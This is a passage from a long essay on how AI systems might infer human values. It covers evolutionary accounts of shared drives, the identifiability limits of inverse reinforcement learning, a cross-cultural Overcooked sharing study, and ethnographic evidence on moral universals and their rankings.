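Functions A and B both fit the ordering. A machine that used either would try to prevent the famine, but the two machines would push society in opposite directions afterwards. The paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that cares only about making paperclips, doesn't fit, because it would make the most paperclips if nobody were left to compete for the steel. Dearnaley accepts that many functions fit, since he doesn't think one balance between freedom and cohesion suits every society. Because the intuitions are fuzzy, some functions will fit only roughly, and people will disagree about whether to accept those functions.

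The ordering also doesn't specify how much worse one outcome is than another. Suppose a policy has a 99 percent chance of turning the famine into the free society and a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. Under function A, the policy is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9, far more than the famine's 3, so the machine should go ahead. If extinction scores −1,000 instead of 0, the function still fits the ordering, but the policy is worth −0.1 and the machine should refuse.

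Dearnaley would presumably want it to refuse. He recommends treating survival as a hard constraint and flourishing as a softer one, and being especially careful with irreversible choices. This seems wise, but the ranking of the four futures doesn't imply it, so he needs an argument about irreversible losses.

Dearnaley's critic in the comments objects that human values conflict too plainly to serve as a standard. He replies that his definition covers only the values that the great majority of people share. That removes many of the contradictions, but the critic answers that people split about evenly over the values they can't satisfy individually, which are the ones politics has to deal with. Dearnaley also leaves open what to do if 2 to 4 percent of people turned out to have different values for genetic reasons.

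### Adaptations that depend on upbringing

Some of the gaps might close once the learner knows how a person grew up. Dearnaley says that people recognise snakes as a category and learn very efficiently from their culture which species to fear, rather than being born afraid of snakes. Two children with the same adaptation can therefore end up afraid of different snakes.

He would treat some differences in values the same way. Suppose people who grow up while their society seems to be in danger consistently give more weight to social cohesion. If this tendency is an adaptation, his definition includes the whole conditional rule, both the condition (apparent danger while growing up) and the response (more weight on cohesion). A woman who grew up in wartime might then prefer the close-knit society while her granddaughter prefers the free one, although they share an evolved rule. To predict either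 woman's preference, the learner would need to know the rule and something about her childhood.

This improves on treating every difference between cultures as an error or an accident. But the grandmother may care about cohesion simply because her teachers praised it, and distinguishing an evolved response to danger from an ordinary lesson takes special evidence. If Dearnaley counted every regular effect of upbringing as an adaptation, his definition would include most of culture, and the drives would no longer narrow the search.

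*Constitutional AI Alignment* gives learning a larger role. It describes human values as having strong, mostly shared genetic components, along with others that come from experience, education and society. Much of the individual variation averages out across large groups, but some social influences are widespread and change over time. Several centuries ago, most people in many countries accepted the enslavement of captured enemies, and now almost nobody does. It also suggests that genes strongly stabilise the cultural part of human values for now, though germ-line genetic engineering could weaken this effect. But the slavery example suggests that the effect is already fairly weak, since people with much the same genes have both defended slavery and abolished it.

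### When a drive misfires

Evolutionary psychologists call an adaptation a "mismatch" when it suited the conditions in which it evolved but works badly in new ones. Dearnaley's example is the taste for sugar and fat. He places the original conditions among hunter-gatherers in Africa during the Middle Stone Age. People have had less time to adapt to farming, and even less to adapt to industry.

Dearnaley imagines AI systems asking what to do about this. They could respect the taste people have and let them eat themselves to death. They could serve the taste people would have if they had evolved for a world of supermarkets, or look for a compromise. Or they could leave the values alone and change the circumstances, perhaps with a better version of the appetite-reducing drug Ozempic.

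Dearnaley admits that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer the question, because it predicts best when a species is in equilibrium with its surroundings. So he looks at how societies respond. When little is at stake, they mostly let people do as they like. As the stakes rise, they add warning labels, nagging and social pressure, and most people want some of this, because they like sugar but don't want to die. He thinks an intelligent species' ability to notice and override a harmful instinct is itself an adaptation.

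Dearnaley distrusts coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a starting definition, because nobody knows whether the extrapolation would settle on an answer, or on only one. He would still use it where a drive is significantly maladaptive and has no easy fix. In those cases, he thinks AI systems should discuss with people what those people would want under Yudkowsky's conditions, to which he adds "also were more evolved". The systems might extrapolate only a certain distance. When a commenter said that the proposal continued CEV more than it replaced CEV, Dearnaley conceded that he had oversimplified by calling it an alternative.

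This exception is hard to keep small. *Evolutionary Psychology*, an article on LessWrong's wiki, describes a man in a bar who finds a woman attractive for her figure and clear complexion. These were once signs of fertility, but hers come from a bra and make-up, and he doesn't mind. Contraception is a clearer case, because it separates sex from reproduction and so is about as maladaptive as a habit can be. Yet many people who think carefully about it are glad to have it, and they would object to a machine that corrected their behaviour to suit their genes. Sugar differs from contraception in that people, on reflection, regret what it does to them. If that is the difference, people can identify the problem by reflecting, and the evolutionary standard adds little.

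Loyalty to one's own group widens the exception further. The critic in the comments warns that values inferred from evolution are likely to be tribal, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley agrees that people tend to assume small tribes, but he calls this maladaptive in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, where he thinks the tribe should be roughly the whole species. Most readers will probably prefer his conclusion, but he needs reflection to extend to strangers the evolved fairness he first relied on to decide whose values count. A learner that followed him would be correcting one of the strongest social drives as well as a craving for sweets.

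### Testing the evolutionary explanation

Dearnaley concedes that evolutionary hypotheses about behaviour are easier to propose than to test, and that quite a lot of the field currently consists of plausible "just-so" hypotheses. He maintains that researchers can test such hypotheses by using ordinary psychological methods and looking for a genetic basis. He adds that with a large and accurate enough simulation they could even experiment on the evolution of values, although this might raise moral problems. He expects the project to require nearly solving evolutionary psychology, and probably neurology and psychology as well, but still thinks this more tractable than settling the disputes of moral philosophy.

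Dearnaley suggests, for instance, that people like flowers because flowers used to mark good places to gather food. This may be true, but an AI system could plan cities without that explanation. It could detect that people like flowers and plant some, and Dearnaley himself says that the liking is reason enough. The explanation would matter if the system had to predict whether plastic flowers would satisfy people, or whether people who never have to gather food will go on caring about gardens. Existing records of what people like would help less with those predictions, so the system would have to rely more on a hypothesis that perhaps nobody has tested.

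## How far does observed behaviour reveal what people value?

Someone who distrusts both surveys and evolutionary guesswork could infer people's values from what they do. Economists do this when they infer shoppers' "revealed preferences" from their purchases, and AI researchers have a more general method called inverse reinforcement learning. An observer can learn a lot about what people value this way if the observer already knows how they turn their values into actions. Without that knowledge, even a complete record of someone's behaviour is consistent with any set of values.

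### From actions to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action an agent might take in each situation. A program then searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a reward function for tasks that people already do well.

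Inferring people's goals can let a machine adapt in ways that copying their actions would not. Suppose a woman drives to work over the same bridge every morning. If the bridge were closed, a machine that copied her would still head for it, while one that had worked out where she was going could take the tunnel. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how accurate an inferred reward has to be depends on its purpose. A false reward is good enough for imitation if it produces the right actions, but not for finding out what the woman values.

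The observer also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people act given what they want. The simplest model assumes that they always choose the best option, but then a man who gives away nine meals and keeps the tenth is hard to explain. A common alternative assumes that people usually choose the better option and make more mistakes when the options are close. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, or noisy choice. For a host who can either give a meal or keep it, the formula is:

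P(give) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·ΔR))

ΔR is how much more he values giving than keeping, and β is how reliably he acts on that difference. If ΔR is 0, he gives half the time. If β is 0, he also gives half the time, because his choices don't depend on what he values. If both are large and positive, he almost always gives.

### The host's 88 percent

Suppose many hungry strangers come to the door, and the host feeds 88 percent of them. Rearranging the formula gives β·ΔR = ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. More visits would make this estimate more precise, but we could still infer only the product of β and ΔR.

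| β | ΔR | What the host is like | P(give) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Wants to give, and acts on it fairly reliably | 88% |
| 2 | 1 | Wants to give half as much, and acts on it twice as reliably | 88% |
| −1 | −2 | Wants to keep the meal, and reliably fails | 88% |

The two hosts who want to give differ less than they seem to. Reward has no natural unit, so halving every reward and doubling β leaves all of a person's choices the same. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity "representational" and regard it as superficial. But the ambiguity matters if someone has to weigh the host's wishes against his neighbour's, because a host with a ΔR of 2 seems to have twice as much at stake as one with a ΔR of 1.

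The explanation that the host wants to keep the meal but acts against his own wishes is a more serious problem. A machine that accepted it would try to help him by locking the larder whenever it saw a stranger on the road.

Now suppose the host gives only 73 percent of the time when nobody is watching, which means β·ΔR is about 1. If β is 1 whether or not anyone is watching, ΔR has fallen from 2 to 1, and reputation accounts for about half of the extra value he places on giving. It accounts for much less than half of his gifts, since he still makes most of them when alone. But perhaps he is more careless when he is alone. Then β might have fallen to 0.5 while ΔR stayed at 2, and reputation would add nothing to the value he places on giving.

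Even if β stays fixed, the other half could come from the host's sympathy, the rule of hospitality, hope of getting something in return, or a belief that God is watching. An experimenter could remove these motives one at a time, but would have to assume each time that the change affected what the host wanted and not how reliably he acted on it.

### Telling values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and slips. Behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward, because for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The proof is almost trivial, since one can define a planner that produces the observed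 behaviour whatever the reward is.

Scientists often face a similar difficulty, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and they deal with it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and some of the shortest explanations are absurd. The host might want nothing at all and behave as he does anyway, or he might want, at every moment, to do exactly what he is doing. Either explanation is only slightly longer than a description of his behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any sensible explanation also produces another that is about as simple, and the backwards host is the generous host reversed in this way.

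They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to include this effect. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that expressed the right answer in a single character. But the mirror image would be a problem even if the conjecture were false.

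Asking the host what he wants wouldn't settle it either if the observer treats his answer as more behaviour. If he wants to keep his dinner but reliably fails to, he could also reliably give the wrong answer when asked.

Nobody believes in the backwards host. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Almost everyone thinks a drunk man's judgement is worse than usual, for example. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions", and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would make it possible to infer the rest.

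Assumptions about innate drives could help an observer rule out some explanations of behaviour. For example, an observer who assumes that animals generally eat because they want food can reject the theory that a man who eats three meals a day is trying to starve himself and failing. Sarma and Hay's seven emotional systems would serve as assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful about treating human biases as sensible adaptations to ancestral conditions, because they think this would be extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

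They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison seems loose, because what a host wants is a fact about him, even if his behaviour doesn't settle it.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't determine the reward, even if the observer knows β and it is positive. People choose an action partly for what it brings now and partly for what it leads to, and their choices reveal only the total.

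Suppose Tomas and Pavel are both hosts with a β of 1. Tomas gets a reward of 2 from giving. Pavel gets nothing from giving itself, but the stranger returns the next day with a favour worth 2.22 to him. If Pavel counts tomorrow's rewards at 0.9 of today's, the favour is worth 0.9 × 2.22 = 2 when he decides. Both men therefore give 88 percent of the time. Once Pavel has given, the favour arrives whatever he does next, so it doesn't affect his later choices. An observer could watch both men for years in the same village without finding a difference.

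Cao and colleagues give a formula for all the rewards that fit. In the notation used earlier for Sotala's theory, it is:

R(s, a) = (1/β)·ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is how often the person takes action a in situation s, and s′ is the next situation. The observer can measure π but can choose any values for V, and each choice gives a reward that would produce exactly the same behaviour. With 50 situations and four possible actions in each, the reward consists of 200 numbers. Behaviour supplies 150 independent facts about them, which leaves 50 numbers free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity comes from the model, so a better statistical method wouldn't remove it.

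If people care about how their actions turn out, the same behaviour can also reflect different values. Suppose a stranger will certainly die without a meal and has an even chance of surviving with one. A host who cares only about the stranger's survival might value it at 4, which makes giving the meal worth 2 on average. A host who follows the rule of hospitality might value giving the meal at 2 whether the stranger lives or dies. With a β of 1, both give 88 percent of the time. If the next stranger has only a one-in-four chance of surviving with a meal, giving it is worth 1 to the host who cares about survival, and he gives 73 percent of the time, while the host who follows the rule still gives 88 percent of the time.

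Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that when the chances of different outcomes change, a reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can imply almost anything about what to do in the new conditions. They also show that the ambiguity can be harmless. If a machine only had to take over the host's job in the same village, with the same kinds of stranger, any reward that fitted his noisy choices would lead it to the same best actions. But people who want to infer human values usually want to use them in conditions that haven't arisen yet.

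### Watching people in different circumstances

An observer could tell Tomas from Pavel by sending them a stranger who was about to emigrate. Tomas would still feed him, but Pavel would have much less reason to. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments is enough to determine the reward, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Observing people who discount the future at different rates can also work. If Pavel valued tomorrow's rewards at 0.45 times today's, the favour would be worth 1 to him and he would give 73 percent of the time, whereas Tomas, if equally impatient, would still give 88 percent of the time. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which two such observations are enough.

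Amin and Singh had already shown that a learner who can choose the environments needs few of them. The number grows with the logarithm of the number of situations, so doubling the situations adds only a fixed number of environments. The learner may not need to find the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a proof that a reward learned in sufficiently varied environments can carry over to a new environment, even if some ambiguity remains.

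These results suggest that varied evidence is very valuable, but real observers will struggle to meet their conditions. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the choice model and the noise level, and that the reward stays the same while the environment changes. An observer can't make Pavel less patient, and could compare him with an impatient neighbour only by assuming that both value the same things. Their result also assumes that reward depends only on the action and the situation, so it doesn't directly cover the host who cares about survival, whose average reward for giving changes with the stranger's chances.

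People who grow up in different cultures may learn to value different things, so comparing cultures may not show how people with the same reward behave in different environments. A further problem is separating the parts of an inferred reward that come from innate drives from the parts that come from culture.

Observing the backwards host in varied environments doesn't expose him either, because he can do the opposite of what he wants in every village he visits. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this ambiguity as worse than the others for that reason.

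### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Most researchers exclude the backwards host by assuming that β is positive. That seems reasonable, but people's mistakes also follow patterns that the noisy-choice formula leaves out. Suppose a man resolves every evening to save some bread for breakfast, then eats it at midnight. The formula treats mistakes as random, so after a month the learner will conclude that he cares very little about breakfast, even though his resolutions and his annoyance every morning suggest that he cares more than that.

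Researchers can build such patterns into the model. Skalse and Abate describe work on people who discount the future hyperbolically, giving extra weight to rewards that are almost within reach, as the man does at midnight. Other researchers have modelled people who dislike risk. A 2021 study by Chan and colleagues found that the wrong behavioural model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

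The observer can also be wrong about a person's options. Someone who sees the host give away his last meal might assume he could have sent the stranger to the inn, not knowing that it burned down last week. The observer would then overestimate how much the host wanted to feed the stranger personally. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about the available options can sometimes make the inference catastrophically wrong.

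A good fit doesn't show that the behavioural model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the noisy-choice model can explain any pattern of behaviour in which the person takes every available action at least occasionally. A learner using this model would therefore find a reward that explains the behaviour of the man with the bread, but the calculation would give no sign that the reward was wrong.

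Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to produce a perfect model of how preferences lead to behaviour, since that would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. They work out which errors the standard models can tolerate. Researchers could also test a model in situations where the person's aim is already clear. A chess player who loses his queen in a tournament was almost certainly trying to win, so researchers can learn something from his games about how people fail. But they would need more evidence to show that people make the same kinds of mistake when choosing a career or a spouse.

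### Inferring values from other values

Even a perfect behavioural model would miss many of a person's values, because most of the things people care about never come up. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx has never had to deal with a scorpion in his bedroom, so nobody could have learned from his behaviour that he wouldn't want one there. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, wouldn't want one either. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), he calls the task of predicting such values "the value generalization problem".

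He thinks it is solvable because many values are instrumental. Anyone who knows that the cousin values his health, and knows what scorpions do, can work out the rest. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person values:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

For example, Miriam is deciding whether to get a flu vaccine. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0. She believes the vaccine would cut her risk from 30 to 10 percent. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, the vaccine is worth −10 − (−30) = 20 to her. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

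De Font-Reaulx criticises standard inverse reinforcement learning for losing this structure. A learner that watched Miriam at the clinic might decide that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. Cao and colleagues help explain why, noting that many methods tacitly assume that people are myopic, which leaves immediate reward as the only explanation for going to the clinic.

His argument is convincing when the observer reasons from ends to means. It would have helped with Sotala's landowners and the aeroplane. Reasoning from means back to ends is much less certain. Miriam may want the vaccine to avoid the flu, to meet a requirement at the hospital where she works, or to protect her grandmother. De Font-Reaulx thinks evidence about a person's beliefs and other values can narrow the possibilities. For example, if a man known to hate anchovies picks up a tin of them, he has probably made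 a mistake.

The method can therefore extend what an observer already knows about people's values, but the observer must know some of those values to begin with. The scorpion is an easy case because nearly everyone wants to avoid pain and stay alive. Innate drives are a good source of such starting points. The rule of hospitality is harder, because a host who values it for its own sake has no deeper aim from which an observer could derive it.

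De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI system should do when a value depends on a false belief. For example, if a man smokes only because he thinks it is harmless, the structure of his values explains why he wants a cigarette, but not whether the system should give him one.

### Learning to share onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried inverse reinforcement learning on people from two cultural groups. They recruited 110 adults in the United States who identified as Latino and 190 who identified as White. Each played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks in adjoining kitchens each try to deliver as many onion soups as possible in 60 seconds.

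In the first round, the participant had onions close to the stove, while the other cook had to walk much further for them. The participant could leave an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this took time away from making soup. The other cook, which participants didn't know was a computer program, signalled for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. The difference was statistically significant, but people within each group varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21.

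The researchers extracted 2,958 short records from this round, each covering the time from when a participant picked up an onion until they put it down. Participants shared the onion in 476 of them. One AI agent learned a reward function from the Latino participants' records, and another from the White participants' records. Both functions had a high value for having onions in one's own pot. With that value set at 1, the value of the other cook having an onion was 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 for the agent trained on White participants.

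To test whether the rewards generalised, Oliveira and colleagues applied them to six new kitchen layouts without further training. The reward learned from Latino participants favoured sharing more strongly in all six. They then tried a different task, in which an agent with a larger income decided at each of 100 steps whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers translated "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource" by hand and kept the learned values. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often.

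This shows that an agent can learn a difference between two groups' behaviour and apply it elsewhere, which it couldn't do by only copying the players' movements. It is weaker evidence that the agent learned the groups' values. An agent that values another agent having money more will tend to give more away. The case that it learned the groups' values depends on whether the people would do the same, and Oliveira and colleagues had no human data for the donation task. They acknowledge that the agents would be culturally misaligned if Latino and White participants didn't differ there as predicted.

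The study also can't show why people gave. A participant might have felt sorry for the other cook, disliked the unfair kitchens, hoped for an onion in return, or responded to a flashing exclamation mark. The researchers didn't measure participants' beliefs or intentions towards the other cook. They chose the 18 numbers that described each moment to the learner, such as the cook's position and whether there was an onion on the bridge. None represented being watched or expecting a favour, so the learner couldn't have attributed a gift to either motive.

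Culture may not explain the whole difference between the groups. Men shared more than women in the first round, and this effect was about twice as large as the difference between the cultural groups. Men made up 48 percent of the Latino participants but only 22 percent of the White ones. The group difference remained when the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. But they sorted the training records by cultural group without balancing them by gender, so the gap between 0.27 and 0.08 may partly reflect the higher share of men in the Latino group.

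People's willingness to share also changed within minutes. In the second round, participants moved to the less convenient kitchen, and the program helped half of them. Those it helped shared about twice as many onions per soup in the third round as they had in the first, while the others hardly changed. The participants who got help may have been grateful, or may have learned that sharing was normal in this game. A reward function learned only from the first round would not have predicted the change.

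Participants received a fixed payment, so giving away an onion lowered their score but not their pay. Paying them for each soup would show how much they would give up. The researchers could also tell some participants that the other cook was a program. If those participants stopped sharing, concern for another person, or for that person's opinion, would explain sharing better than a habit of responding to requests.

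## What does a sample of human cultures show, and what does it miss?

The second step of the general recipe is to sample the cultures in which people have expressed their shared drives. Researchers can watch what people do, read about what their communities approve of, or ask what matters to them. The results suggest that most societies approve of many of the same things, but people act differently and often disagree about which value should come first.

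### Bargaining in 15 small societies

The ultimatum game is a simple way to compare behaviour. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would settle on the smallest possible offer. University students, the subjects of nearly all the early experiments, instead offer 40 to 45 percent on average and refuse offers of 20 percent about half the time.

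In *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) tested whether this was human nature or particular to students. They took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. The 564 pairs each played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. The table shows results for five of the societies.

| People | Average offer | Offers refused | Sharing in everyday life |
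|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 58% | 4 of 20 | A designated person divides each whale among the crew and others |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters give up their own share of the meat they bring home |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | Accepting a gift puts the receiver in debt |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | People share meat, but they complain and sometimes hide it |
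| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Each family is almost entirely self-sufficient |

(The Lamalera refusals aren't comparable with the rest, because the researcher there showed people invented offers that averaged 30 percent.)

People did not play as purely selfish players would in any of the 15 societies. Responders in about half of them accepted nearly any offer, but proposers rarely offered the minimum. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau refused offers above half about as readily as offers below it. Refusing a large offer makes sense there because people, as in much of Melanesia, use large gifts to gain status, and the giver can later demand repayment in an unwelcome form.

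Two features of a society helped to predict its average offer. One was how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperation outside the immediate family. The other was a combined measure of market involvement, settlement size and political complexity. Together they accounted for 47 percent of the variation between societies. But the researchers had ranked the societies themselves, by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone agreed, and they couldn't tell whether markets made people more generous or the other way round. Membership of a society also accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers, so knowing that a man was Hadza would be little help in predicting his offer.

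The games measure behaviour, and inferring a value from an offer is as uncertain as inferring one from the host's gift. A proposer may offer 40 percent because he likes fairness or because he fears a refusal. Henrich and colleagues removed the second motive in three societies by having people play the dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse. Average offers fell from 44 to 31 percent among the Orma of Kenya, from 33 to 20 among the Hadza, and from 37 to 32 among the Tsimane of Bolivia. Fear of refusal therefore seems to explain part of the original offers, and a larger part in some societies than in others.

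People may also treat the game as a familiar custom. When the Orma played a third game, in which everyone can contribute to a shared fund, they recognised it as *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for a road or a school, and gave generously. A learner that saw only the contributions might conclude that the Orma value strangers' welfare highly, when they were following the custom of *harambee*.

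### What 60 societies approve of

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) studied norms instead of behaviour. They tested a theory they call "morality-as-cooperation", which holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. It predicts that people everywhere will regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property.

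The researchers searched an archive of ethnographies, the reports that anthropologists write after living with a people. For each of 60 societies, the archive held at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one trained ethnographer had stayed for more than a year and knew the language. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs. Two of the researchers and a third person who didn't know the hypothesis read these for signs that people considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad.

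They found 962 such signs, and 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property. The researchers found approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies, of helping kin in 47 and of bravery in 32, but of fair division in only 9.

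The 51 societies where the coders didn't find fairness may still value it. The coders counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute, and left out much general praise for sharing. Societies with more text in the archive also tended to show more of the seven values (a correlation of 0.43), so some values are probably missing because nobody wrote about them.

The near-perfect agreement is impressive, but the method made agreement easy to find. Under the coding rules, "the mere mention of 'family loyalty' or 'property rights'" counted as approval. The theory can also accommodate exceptions, since it allows for people condemning one form of cooperation when it gets in the way of a larger one. In a comment printed with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom wasn't sure what would falsify the theory. He added that people everywhere moralise about things that have little to do with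 cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead. If he is right, the seven values are at most some of the moral values that societies share.

Hospitality, the rule that may have motivated the host, isn't among the seven. Curry and colleagues leave open whether their theory can explain it. The anthropologist Donald Brown included hospitality in a 1991 list of human universals, but they point out that he gave no data for the list.

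Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to search the texts for words associated with each of the seven values. They checked the results against the earlier hand-coding and again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living. This makes it less likely that the first result depended on the choice of 60 societies or on the coders' judgement. But the new study used the same archive, so it also misses whatever the ethnographers overlooked.

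### What people report about themselves

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a survey in which people rate how important each value on a list is as a guiding principle in their own lives. For work he published in 1992, he collected answers from students in 20 countries. Curry and colleagues cite these answers as evidence that people widely approve of helping their group, returning favours and respecting superiors.

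They also explain why such surveys can't test their theory. Most questionnaires ask whether a person or society has some trait, not whether it is morally good. A man can think courage is a virtue and still truthfully report that it plays little part in his life. Most respondents are also students or people with internet access, who may resemble one another more than they resemble their grandparents. These surveys are also open to all the doubts about stated preferences, including that people may want to give the answer their neighbours expect.

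### Sharing values but not their order

Suppose the host has a hungry child and only one meal when the stranger knocks. Nearly every society approves of feeding one's children, and many approve of feeding guests. A list that contains both values won't help him choose whom to feed unless it also ranks them.

Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so societies could share all seven and still disagree about almost every hard case. Curry and colleagues could record only whether a society held a value, not how strongly, but their impression from the reading was that the ranking varied. Family seemed to trump group in some societies and the reverse in others. In some, a man had an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while in others the wish to keep the group together overrode that duty. Curry and colleagues noted 18 other places where an ethnographer described two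 of the values in conflict, and half of these conflicts were between family and group.

Curry and colleagues' theory predicts this variation. People who live among relatives should care most about duties to kin, and people who trade with strangers should care more about fairness, because the two groups face different problems of cooperation. This would fit the bargaining games, in which people more involved in markets made larger offers to anonymous partners. But Curry and colleagues treat the prediction as a conjecture to test.

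Some evidence suggests that people also agree on rankings. The supplement to Curry and colleagues' article lists an earlier study of antisocial offences in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which found that people generally agreed on how to rank them. Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported in 2001 that average rankings of broad values were also much alike across many nations, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom.

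These results are compatible with sharp disagreement over particular decisions. Most people rank murder as worse than theft, but few decisions require anyone to choose between them. In harder cases, two respectable values conflict, and a general ranking is a poor guide. In the four-country study that produced Re3Culture, people's broad priorities predicted how they ordered values in a particular situation only slightly better than guessing. The host might put family first in general and still think that a child who ate at noon can wait until morning.

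He may also need to know how much more one value matters than the other. If he could split the meal, the order of the values alone wouldn't determine the portions. Dearnaley's partial ordering of futures also didn't specify how much better one future was than another.

### Societies that copy one another

Suppose ten villages all hold that a host must feed a guest. If each arrived at the rule separately, their agreement would be good evidence that something about human life leads people to it. But if the villages inherited the rule from a common ancestral village, or borrowed it from a neighbour, it was invented only once and they provide only one independent case. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1888 when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs.

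Copying reduces the number of independent cases in a sample. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss:

effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of societies, m is the number in each family of related societies, and ρ measures how alike the members of a family are, from 0 (no more alike than unrelated societies) to 1 (identical). If 60 societies came in 12 families of five, and ρ were 0.5, they would provide as much information as 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20 independent ones. The numbers are invented, and real societies don't fall into equal families, but the loss of information can be large.

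Curry and colleagues used a sample that anthropologists had constructed to reduce the problem of counting related societies as independent evidence. It draws on six regions of the world, but they acknowledge that it doesn't remove the problem. Henrich and colleagues listed each society's language family as a rough guide to relatedness. The Au and the Gnau belong to the same family and played the ultimatum game in the same unusual way, so it would be a mistake to count them as two separate discoveries of how a gift economy affects bargaining. Yet neighbours don't always copy one another. The Achuar and the Quichua of Conambo, in Ecuador, mix and intermarry often. The researchers paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of a refusal, but the Achuar offered 43 percent on average and the Quichua 25 percent.

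How much Galton's problem matters depends on what the sample is for. A researcher who wants to know why people value hospitality has to separate societies that developed the value independently from those that copied it. This isn't necessary if the aim is only to learn what people value now, because people can care just as much about a value their ancestors borrowed. Even a value that many societies developed independently need not be innate, since people facing the same problem may work out the same answer.

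### Whose values got written down

*Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years and writing for about 5,000, so the written record covers less than 2 percent of the species' history. The ethnographic record is much shorter. Curry and colleagues' sources date from 1704 to 2009, and half of them appeared after 1967. By then, many small societies had traders, missionaries or a colonial government nearby. Requiring at least 1,200 pages of good description for each society improves the quality of the evidence, but it excludes every people who died out or scattered before an anthropologist arrived.

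Until recently, most people couldn't write, even in literate societies. A landlord might complain in his letters about thieving tenants, while the tenants left no record of what they thought of the rent. Someone who read only the letters would conclude that this society valued property and obedience. Ethnographers can partly correct for this by talking to people who don't write, though they may spend more time with chiefs and elders than with servants. Deference to superiors appeared in 35 of the 60 societies, but the counts don't show how many of the people who deferred approved of it.

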